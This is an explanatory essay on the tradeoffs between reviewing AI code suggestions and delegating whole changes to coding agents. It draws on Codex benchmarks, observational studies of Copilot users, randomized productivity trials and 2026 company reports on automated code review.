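# Code Snippets for Review or Whole Programs by Agents: Tradeoffs and Evidence

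## Two ways to get code from a language model

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, including source code, and produces new text by continuing what a user gives it. Programmers use coding tools built on these models in two ways. In the first, the tool provides a snippet, which can be anything from part of a line to a single function, and the programmer reads it and decides whether to use it. In the second, called delegated generation, the programmer describes what the software should do to a coding agent, a system that edits files, runs commands and revises its work until it returns a whole change or a whole program. Delegated generation usually saves more labour, and it also changes how often a person looks at the code and how much they have to take in at once.

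### From completion to asynchronous agents

Code completion came first. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls Copilot the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a language model. It worked inside the editor, showing a likely continuation as the programmer typed code or a plain-English comment. The programmer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

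After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers also began asking chatbots to explain unfamiliar code, find errors and write fragments, which they copied into their own files. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a rival code editor, added chat to the editor, so the model could use the surrounding code directly. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) class both completion and chat as copilots, tools that "assist the developer but are not in command".

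In early 2025 several of these products added agents. A synchronous agent takes a written task, moves through the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The programmer watches, approves edits and steers the agent as it works. An asynchronous agent does the same work alone. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also work this way.

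| Mode | Who settles the design | Who writes | Who runs the code | What the programmer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Programmer | Programmer, with suggested lines | Programmer | Each suggestion, before it stays in the file |
| Chat | Programmer, sometimes after asking for options | Model drafts, programmer fits the draft in | Programmer | Each answer |
| Synchronous agent | Agent proposes, programmer can redirect | Agent | Agent, in the programmer's sight | Edits and test output as they arrive |
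| Asynchronous agent | Agent, within the task description | Agent | Agent, often on a remote machine | The finished change |

You can't reliably tell the mode from the product's name. In a study run in April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues classed Cursor as a copilot with no ability to act on its own. A year later, Demirer and colleagues classed it as a synchronous agent, and they listed Copilot in all three of their categories: completion, synchronous agent and asynchronous agent. A programmer can use Codex or Claude Code either way, working through small subtasks with the agent, then handing it a larger one and coming back to a finished change. For Demirer and colleagues, the practical distinction lies more in the complexity of the task and the degree of supervision than in the technology.

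### One small task, done twice

Suppose a website's sign-up form accepts any text in the email field, and people who mistype their addresses never receive the confirmation message. The team wants the form to reject text that cannot be an email address, so someone files an issue, which is an entry in the project's task tracker.

Suppose a programmer picks up the issue and works with completion. She opens the file that handles the form, and before the tool has produced anything she has made several decisions: whether to check the address in the visitor's browser, on the server or in both places, and whether the check should be strict or should catch only obvious slips. She starts a function called `isValidEmail`, and the tool offers the rest:

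```
function isValidEmail(address) {
  return /^[A-Za-z0-9._-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,4}$/.test(address);
}
```

The middle line holds a regular expression, a pattern that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. It looks plausible and runs, but it rejects `anna+news@example.org`, because the pattern allows no plus sign before the @, and every address whose domain ends in more than four letters, such as `.photography`. Some people cannot sign up, and the failure is silent because no error appears anywhere. Whether she catches it depends on how well she reads one dense line, but it is the only line in front of her at that moment, and she knows what she wanted it to do.

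She corrects the line or accepts it, then writes the function call and the error message, perhaps using another suggestion or two. She starts the site on her own machine, tries a few addresses, and runs the test suite, the automated checks that the program must pass. When the form works, she records her edits as a commit, a reversible set of changes with a short description. The commit sits on a branch, a separate copy of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, one of them merges it. Users get the new check with the next release, a numbered version of the software. By then two people have seen the validation code, the developer while writing it and her colleague during review.

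With an asynchronous agent, the programmer only assigns the task and reviews the result. She writes an issue, such as "Validate the email address on the sign-up form", and assigns it to the agent as she would to a colleague. According to Demirer and colleagues, GitHub's agent then starts up on a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies her, and she can request revisions or merge the changes.

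Her one-line issue left nearly every decision to the agent, which has made them all by the time she looks. It may have put the check only on the server. It may have used an outside library instead of a pattern, which gives the team another piece of software to keep up to date. If it wrote the same faulty pattern, it may well have also written tests that rest on the same assumption and therefore pass. They try `anna@example.org` and `anna.example.org` but never an address with a plus sign. The programmer receives a diff, a listing of added and removed lines, with the faulty line among eighty others. The diff is spread over perhaps four or five files and comes with a summary and a row of green ticks.

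A longer issue would help. She could list addresses that must pass and addresses that must fail, and the agent's test run would then check the code against her intentions. But she would be doing part of the design herself and working out the awkward cases before any code exists, which is much of the work in a task this small. With a synchronous agent, she could leave the issue vague and still see the pattern go into the file, provided she read the edits before approving them.

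### Where the check falls

With snippets, the programmer checks the code every few lines. She has to know where the next piece belongs, so she stays familiar with the code, and a misunderstanding usually means redoing only a few lines. This checking takes time. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifying suggestions took up a significant part of the work with completions. An agent does the typing, the running and much of the debugging, but the human check becomes a single reading of a large finished change, by someone who may not have opened those files before. Demirer and colleagues estimate that coding activity rose further with each generation of tools, though releases rose much less.

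In their economic model, completion multiplies the programmer's own effort, so effort *h* produces *B* × *h*, where *B* is greater than 1. The useful output of delegated work is instead min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the agent generates, *h* is the effort she spends on review, and *φ* is the amount of generated work she can review per unit of effort. If the agent opens ten pull requests in a day and she has time to review four, the useful output is four, and a faster agent would not increase it. Code that needs less reading raises *φ*. Full automation, in this model, is the limit at which nobody has to read anything.

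The model's most doubtful assumption is that unreviewed code is worth nothing. The tools don't require a programmer to read code before merging it. She can approve a pull request after a glance, or try the form in a browser, see that it rejects "hello" and never open the diff. Programmers call accepting generated code by its visible behaviour "vibe coding". If she works this way, she also merges the other six pull requests, with any faults they contain. A programmer can skim a completion too, but she has to skip the check many times to let through as much unread code as one careless approval does.

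Reading code helps programmers understand the codebase as well as catch errors. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that review should find problems before they ship and build a shared understanding of the codebase across the team, but deals mainly with the first. A programmer who assembles snippets picks up some of that understanding as she works, while one who delegates to an agent has to get it from reading the diff. The Claude Code team says that none of its members keeps a complete mental model of its codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). That was probably true of big projects before agents as well, but people who knew part of the code had usually written or reviewed it.

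### How much code AI writes in 2026

Google and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the leading models, report that AI now produces most of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the share at over 80% of merged code for May 2026, according to *The 80% Threshold* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also reports that the daily volume of code per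 engineer over the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

These percentages are not directly comparable. Google counts new code, Anthropic's May figure counts merged code, and its September figure counts "contributions", which Anthropic does not define. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the term could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not say how much generated code reaches users without human edits, and it acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Both companies sell the tools whose use they are reporting. There is no measured share for the industry as a whole. The closest figure in the EconoTimes article comes from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes code-checking software.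 Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

The published shares of AI-written code also don't separate completions that an engineer accepted from changes that an agent made whole. Pichai has since called the number "like meaningless", arguing that AI now influences every piece of code Google's engineers touch (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). He prefers to cite results, and says that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's Gemini 4 model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and Google had to roll back a third fewer (Mint, *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*). A four-week before-and-after comparison cannot establish that Argon caused either result.

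How closely people read the code is a separate question, and practice changed within the year. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that the company's output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck; its customers said that many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Wang writes that between May and September the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 to more than 30,000. Claude Code has a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90% of the code and the team has moved most of the reading to machines. A second agent reviews each change before the pull request is opened. Several more agents then look for bugs, others vote on their findings, and a separate pass covers security. A classifier then sorts the change by risk to determine whether no person, one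 person or two must approve it.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of Wang's article, gives examples of the tiers. Documentation and additions behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release) need no human approval once the automated reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval. The email check would presumably count as an ordinary product change, but might need no human approval if the team put it behind a flag. But another account from inside the company, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, says that an internal agent merges more than half of all Anthropic's code while engineers keep "owning final approval". For the lowest tier, that description holds only if approving the rules counts as approving the changes.

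In November 2026 Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement called Claude Ship. A team writes its approval policy in a repository file, which can let Claude approve routine changes and reserve others for a person (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). Once a pull request is open, other agents handle failed checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic argues that human approval for every change is easy to keep up "when people write every line", but no longer is. It also warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

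The company's main evidence that less human reading does no harm comes from the Claude Code team, whose merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This supports the company's claim, since the team could have expected the share of reverts to rise along with the number of merges. But the team can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault and traces it to that change. A sign-up form that rejects every email address with a plus sign could do so for months before anyone reverted the change responsible.

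## Early GitHub Copilot and how programmers checked its suggestions

GitHub opened a free preview of Copilot in June 2021, a year before the full launch. Editors had long completed the names of variables and functions as the programmer typed, and Copilot showed its longer suggestions in the same place. The suggestions came from a version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. OpenAI's tests of Codex largely explain why the first product offered a few lines at a time and left the rest to the programmer.

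### What Codex could write in 2021

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's general language models on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects. They tested the result on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems they wrote by hand because the training data already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do), and the model writes the rest. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The problems have an average of 7.7 tests each.

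The score is called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, the team generated *n* = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the 200 are all wrong. If 20 of the 200 attempts at a problem are right, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

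The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on pass@1 and a little over 70% on pass@100. GPT-3, its general-purpose predecessor, solved none of the problems. Codex's success rate varied widely even among functions only a few lines long. Its code for adding one to every number in a list was correct 90% of the time, but its code for summing the odd numbers in even positions was correct only 17% of the time. It did far worse on APPS, a set of problems that mostly require a complete program. Its first attempt solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.14% of the interview-level ones. Part of that gap comes from the unfamiliar format, since the team had not trained Codex on APPS.

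In a separate experiment on the effect of length, the team wrote docstrings that chained together several of 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so four more would divide it by between 16 and 81. The team noted that a human programmer who can chain two such operations can usually chain six. Codex also lost track of which operation belonged to which variable. When a prompt asked it to change three of four numbers and return the product of all four, it left one of the three unchanged and multiplied only two.

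Code like that looks reasonable at a glance, and "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" named over-reliance as one of the main risks of using such models. It suggested that novices were especially at risk, and said that safe use required human oversight and vigilance. It also reported that Codex wrote worse code when the existing code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. This matters for completion, where the prompt is whatever the programmer has written so far, including any mistakes.

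### How errors compound

Suppose a program has 20 parts, a model gets each part right 95% of the time, and the parts succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per part, it would be about 82%. To get the whole program right 95% of the time, the model would need about 99.7% on each part. Codex fell far short of that on chained operations, where each extra step cut its success rate to between a third and a half of its previous level.

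With snippets, a programmer reads each part before the next one builds on it, which stops some of the errors from accumulating. The 36% chance that the whole program is right assumes that no person or machine goes back to fix errors. An agent that runs the program can find a faulty part and rewrite it. If it finds and repairs four out of every five faulty parts, each part ends up right 99% of the time, and the chance for the whole program rises to 82%. The attempts are then no longer independent, because whether a given part ends up right depends on what happened when the parts ran together.

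Errors in different parts of a program aren't fully independent, because a model that misreads the task may get several parts wrong for the same reason. When errors cluster, more programs have no errors at all. If all 20 parts fail together or not at all, the program is right 95% of the time. Running tests won't fix these errors if the tests share the misreading, as in the sign-up example. Only the errors that tests miss still compound across parts.

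The Codex team measured how much even crude testing could help. For each APPS problem, they generated 1,000 programs and discarded those that failed the three examples in the problem's description. Choosing one of the remaining programs solved about 23% of the introductory problems, compared with 4% without the filter. The team saw that an autocomplete tool could not work this way, because a half-written function usually has no tests and a programmer doesn't want to look through many alternatives. The tool therefore had to pick one completion for the programmer to judge.

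### From a pause in typing to an accepted line

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub describe how Copilot suggests code. An editor plug-in identifies points where a completion might be appropriate and sends some of the surrounding code to the model on a remote server. If the programmer continues typing before the response arrives, the plug-in drops the request. Otherwise, it selects how much of the response to show and displays the suggestion in grey at the cursor. The programmer accepts it by pressing Tab and rejects it by pressing Escape or continuing to type. She can also request a separate pane with up to ten alternatives.

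The GitHub team emailed 17,420 preview users a survey about their productivity and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. The averages per person show how many suggestions users did not keep.

| Event over four weeks | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Points where a completion might be appropriate | 13,085 |
| Completions shown | 1,872 |
| Completions accepted | 504 |
| Still mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |
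| Still exactly as accepted after ten minutes | 241 |

Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw, and accepted suggestions averaged 53 characters, roughly one line of code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) cites similar acceptance rates for an internal tool at Meta (about 22%) and one at Google (25–34%).

Acceptance rate was also the usage measure that best predicted how productive people felt, though the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted code that survived ten minutes unchanged had no correlation with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues reason that a suggestion worth reworking can help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. That is plausible, but the survey measured only how fast people felt they worked, and the matched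 data cover only about 12% of those invited. Ziegler and colleagues also warn against treating acceptance rate as a target. A tool that split each suggestion in half and offered the halves in turn would probably raise its acceptance rate without being more useful.

### How long the checking took

A count of accepted suggestions doesn't measure the work of reading them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 people at a large organisation, from interns to senior engineers, a coding task of up to 20 minutes using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session and labelled each part with an activity from a list, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or checking one.

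Programmers spent an average of 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second, at 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything to do with Copilot, including waiting for it and wording comments for it, took just over half. The time spent varied widely between people, and the study had no group working without Copilot, so it can't show whether checking took more time than the typing and searching it replaced. Eleven of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before.

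The recordings also showed that participants sometimes accepted a suggestion and checked it afterwards, either because the editor colours accepted code, which makes it easier to read, or because they wanted to see what Copilot would offer next. They went on to edit 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Participants spent about 3 seconds on each deferred suggestion before accepting it, but an average of 15 seconds (median 6.5) when later checking is included. For suggestions they had checked first, including later rechecking raised the average from 4 seconds to 7.

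How closely programmers read Copilot's suggestions depended a good deal on whether they already knew what they wanted. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, talk through their work on tasks in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java. In what the paper calls acceleration, the programmer has already broken the task into small pieces and uses Copilot to type the next one faster. In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. Participants spent 104.7 minutes in acceleration and 248.6 in exploration, partly because some of the tasks deliberately involved unfamiliar libraries.

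In acceleration, people checked a suggestion by comparing its shape with the code they had in mind, looking for an expected function name or a loop in the right place. They accepted or rejected it within moments. They liked suggestions that stopped at the end of the line, and longer ones interrupted them. One participant dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, and three had switched Copilot off before the study because its suggestions distracted them. This quick check works well when programmers could have written the line themselves, but they can easily miss a wrong detail in a line with the right shape, like the email pattern that allowed no plus sign.

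In exploration, participants wrote comments as prompts, compared alternatives, read the code line by line and checked the documentation. They were also more willing to accept a large block and edit it down. Some took it as a good sign when several alternatives used the same function, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the alternatives all come from one model and can share its mistakes. Even a careful reader may not know enough to see the fault. Copilot gave one participant code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant never found the cause, spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation, and did not finish the task.

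### Preferred, but not clearly faster

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) compared Copilot with Intellisense, the editor's ordinary completion, which suggests one name or keyword at a time. They asked 24 people, nearly all of them students, to do one Python task with Copilot and another with Intellisense. There were three tasks of increasing difficulty, each with a 20-minute limit, and participants could search the web with either tool.

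Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. Yet participants finished only about a minute sooner with it on average (9:18 against 10:23), a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53). Five people failed to finish with Copilot and two with Intellisense, a gap also too small to be sure of. The averages leave out these unfinished tasks, and if each is counted as 20 minutes, the two tools' averages are within half a minute of each other. The study is more useful for showing where the time went than for measuring speed, which later trials with more participants can do better.

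Three of the five Copilot failures began with incorrect generated code that the participant could not fix. In one, the task was to collect all the links from a web page. Copilot offered a regular expression, which is a very hard way to do that, and the participant was still trying to repair it when time ran out. The same participant had said of some accepted code, "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later". Half of the participants found generated code hard to understand or change, and several discarded a whole suggestion because starting again seemed easier than finding the mistake. For four others, Copilot wrote almost the entire task correctly. Three of those who finished the hardest task had broken it into smaller pieces and prompted for each one, which also avoided the long chains that Codex handled badly.

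Most suggestions save or waste a few seconds, but an occasional one wastes many minutes. A programmer could therefore have good reason to like the tool and still get no more done in a day.

### A break-even example

In a hypothetical example, a programmer spends 3 seconds reading each of ten suggestions, or 30 seconds in total. She accepts three, and each saves her 20 seconds of typing or looking things up, or 60 seconds in total. She is 30 seconds ahead, before subtracting any time she spends fixing the accepted code.

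Suppose one accepted suggestion contains a bug that she misses and later spends ten minutes finding. She has lost 600 seconds to gain 30, so she needs 20 batches as good as the first, or 200 suggestions, to make up the loss. At about 22 suggestions per active hour, the rate in GitHub's usage data, that takes roughly nine hours of coding. She breaks even if one in every 60 suggestions she accepts contains such a bug. Only extra bugs count, since she would have made some mistakes typing the code herself.

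The result depends heavily on the reading time. Three seconds is about right for glancing at a suggestion and rejecting it, but Mozannar and colleagues measured an average of 7 seconds for suggestions that people checked and then accepted. With 7 seconds for each of the three accepted suggestions and 3 for each of the rest, the gain shrinks from 30 seconds to 18, and one ten-minute bug in every 100 acceptances would cancel it. If she spends only one second on each of the ten suggestions and accepts the same three, she seems to gain 50 seconds, but she will probably miss more bugs. The example counts only bugs that she eventually finds. One that reaches users or opens a security hole can do far more harm than ten minutes of lost work, and the harm may fall on someone else.

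### Completion tools since 2022

The models soon improved. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a first-attempt HumanEval score of 47.0% for a later OpenAI model and 69.5% for a version of Code Llama, a model whose weights anyone could download. By spring 2025 Copilot no longer relied on a single model. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues describe a light, fast model for completions and a choice of larger ones for chat, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copilot presumably used the lighter model for completions because they have to arrive before the programmer types on. By then it could also suggest changes to existing code, shown as a diff for the programmer to review, as well as new text at the cursor.

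As suggestions improve, accepted code contains fewer bugs, but the number that programmers miss doesn't necessarily fall in the same proportion. Someone who has just accepted 50 correct lines in a row has less reason to read the next one closely. The Codex team warned in 2021 that "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it, could become harder to guard against as the models improved.

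## Randomized trials of coding assistants

Recordings of early Copilot users show where their time went, but not how long the same work would have taken without the tool. A randomized trial measures that difference by assigning the tool to people or tasks by chance. With enough people or tasks, the two groups differ on average only in the use of the tool, so a gap in speed probably comes from it. Researchers usually report the result with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the tool may have made no difference. Results from trials run between 2022 and 2025 vary widely. In one, programmers took less than half as long with an assistant as without one, and in another they took about a fifth longer with it.

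### Set tasks against the clock

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022. They gave 45 of them Copilot and a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 worked without it, and both groups could search the web as usual. Everyone had to write a toy version of an HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages, in JavaScript. It only had to take a request as text and return the correct reply as text, with no network involved. Each participant was timed from copying the starter files until the code first passed all twelve tests, which participants could read. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

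The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The commonly quoted figure from this trial, "55.8% faster", is the reduction in time, so the Copilot group worked more than twice as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 21% to 89%. The averages include only people who finished, apparently 35 in each group. The result still holds when the four slowest participants, all in the control group, are excluded.

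This is good evidence that Copilot sped up this task. But a basic web server is a textbook exercise, and the model's training data probably included many of them. Peng and colleagues didn't assess the code beyond the twelve tests, and three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Programmers at ANZ Bank also did coding tasks faster with Copilot, with an average gain of 42.36%, according to *Dear Diary* (2024), a paper on a different workplace trial.

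Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, built on the web-server exercise with a task closer to office work. In the summer of 2024 they gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines that none of them had seen. The engineers had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product, update the build and test files, and get every test to pass. Half of them, chosen at random, could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to the surrounding code, and a box that turns a plain-English request into an edit at the cursor. All three make suggestions that the programmer can accept or reject.

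The AI group averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the control group's 114. The main analysis uses the logarithm of each person's time, so that a few very slow sessions count for less, and adjusts for seniority and working habits. It estimates a saving of about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The difference was statistically significant without adjustment (*p* = 0.038) but not with it (*p* = 0.086). One likely reason is that 44% of the AI group, but only 28% of the control group, normally coded for five or more hours a day, and those people finished faster in either group. Google's engineers probably did save time, but the trial was too small to measure how much, and Google was testing its own tools.

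### Ordinary work at three companies

A set task is easy to measure cleanly, but coding is only part of a developer's week. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials that companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. The companies gave some developers access before others, and all of them continued their usual work. Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests per week, pooling data from 4,867 developers, slightly fewer than the companies enrolled.

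| Company | Developers enrolled | When access differed | Extra pull requests among users (standard error) | 95% interval | Weight in combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Eight months from September 2022 | 27.4% (12.9) | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | Four months from July 2023 | 17.9% (18.7) | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | About six weeks in autumn 2023 | 54.0% (42.6) | −30% to 138% | 6% |
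| Combined | | | 26.1% (10.3) | 6% to 46% | |

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the trial. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the combined figure's interval is 26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or 5.9% to 46.3%. Copilot users probably completed more pull requests, but the true gain could be small or nearly 50%. The combined figure weights each company by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which is why the company with the most developers gets only 6% of the weight.

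The single-company results were noisy partly because output varies so much. Developers completed a pull request in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. The companies also couldn't make anyone use Copilot. To estimate its effect on the people who did, Cui and colleagues roughly divide the difference in output between developers with and without access by the difference in take-up. Suppose developers with access complete 10% more pull requests, and 40% of them use the tool while nobody in the other group does. The effect on a user is then 25%. But the division also magnifies chance differences. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group with access signed up, which would multiply any random gap by about 12, so the analysis gives such periods little weight. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial in early May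 because the control group wanted Copilot as well. The electronics manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks, leaving little time for a difference to appear.

Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Records of who used Copilot in that trial are missing. Under cautious assumptions about usage, the estimated effect is a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21.3%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

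Random assignment made a large difference to these estimates. When Cui and colleagues ignored it and compared how output changed in people who adopted Copilot and people who hadn't, the estimated gain fell from 27.4% to 7.6% at Microsoft and rose from 17.9% to 52.7% at Accenture. Demirer and colleagues' later estimate for autocomplete is observational, so it may be biased in either direction.

The pull-request counts are weak evidence about quality, but the companies' build records give some indication of it. Building turns source code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code contains certain kinds of error. Accenture's Copilot users built their code 92% more often, and their build success rate fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions before checking them and relying on the build to find mistakes, similar to the deferred checking that Mozannar and colleagues recorded.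 At Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed.

Recent hires at Microsoft completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for longer-serving developers. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), though Cui and colleagues present greater gains for less experienced developers as one of their main findings.

### Maintainers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects and knew their code extremely well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and most were many years old.

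Each developer listed real issues, ideally taking no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that issue. Developers could use any AI tool or none when it was allowed; otherwise, they could not use generative AI, including Copilot-style completion, but could still use web search and the editor's ordinary completion of names. METR paid $150 an hour, so developers didn't earn more by rushing.

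Randomizing each task allows a comparison of the same developer's work with and without AI, which matters with only 16 people. Fixing the task list beforehand also prevents AI from changing what counts as a task. In a trial that counts pull requests, a tool could raise the count merely by leading people to split their work into smaller ones.

Developers reported the time they spent before and after code review, and Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 completed issues:

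```
log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε
```

*T* is the time an issue took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and *ε* covers everything else. The percentage change in time is exp(*β*) − 1. The model includes the forecast to correct for difficulty, because random assignment happened to put slightly longer issues on the AI side (an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106). The raw averages differ by 34%, but after the correction, issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. That is about 23 extra minutes on an issue that would have taken two hours. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that allows for variation between developers gives a somewhat wider interval.

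The developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On issues where AI was allowed, they used AI completion on the vast majority, Cursor's agent on 55% and its chat on 48%. Many issues therefore involved more than one mode, and the trial can't show which mode slowed the developers down.

METR's staff and contractors watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding recordings with gaps, rule-breaking or times that didn't match the developer's own report, they had 84 hours covering 74 issues. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

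Those two activities can't account for the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they take about 15 of the 119. The remaining 104 minutes are still more than the whole task took without AI, even though the tools wrote some of the code. Prompting, idle time and recovering from bad output presumably make up the difference. The shares are rough estimates because METR labelled the shorter recordings first and developers often didn't record small changes made after review.

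### What the developers believed

Before randomization, the METR developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists METR asked predicted a 39% cut, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers were quite good at judging their work in other ways. Their forecasts for individual issues correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they knew roughly which issues would be long. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on issues where they expected it to save a third or more of the time. They misjudged the overall effect, which is hard to notice because nobody does the same issue twice, once with AI and once without.

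In the web-server trial, by contrast, participants who used Copilot estimated their average gain at 35%, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate of what they would have gained. The people who had used it may therefore have been reporting a general expectation more than their own experience.

Developers can also value a tool for reasons other than speed. Some of METR's participants said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work produced, and warned that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

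### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Most of these checks split an already small trial into subsets, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

Most of the six explanations they rejected were ways the experiment itself could have misled them. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, which counts against an unfamiliar editor as the cause. Where both measures existed, the screen recordings implied a 25% slowdown and the self-reported times implied 24%. Developers broke the no-AI rule in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings. The models they used were not outdated by the standards of early 2025.

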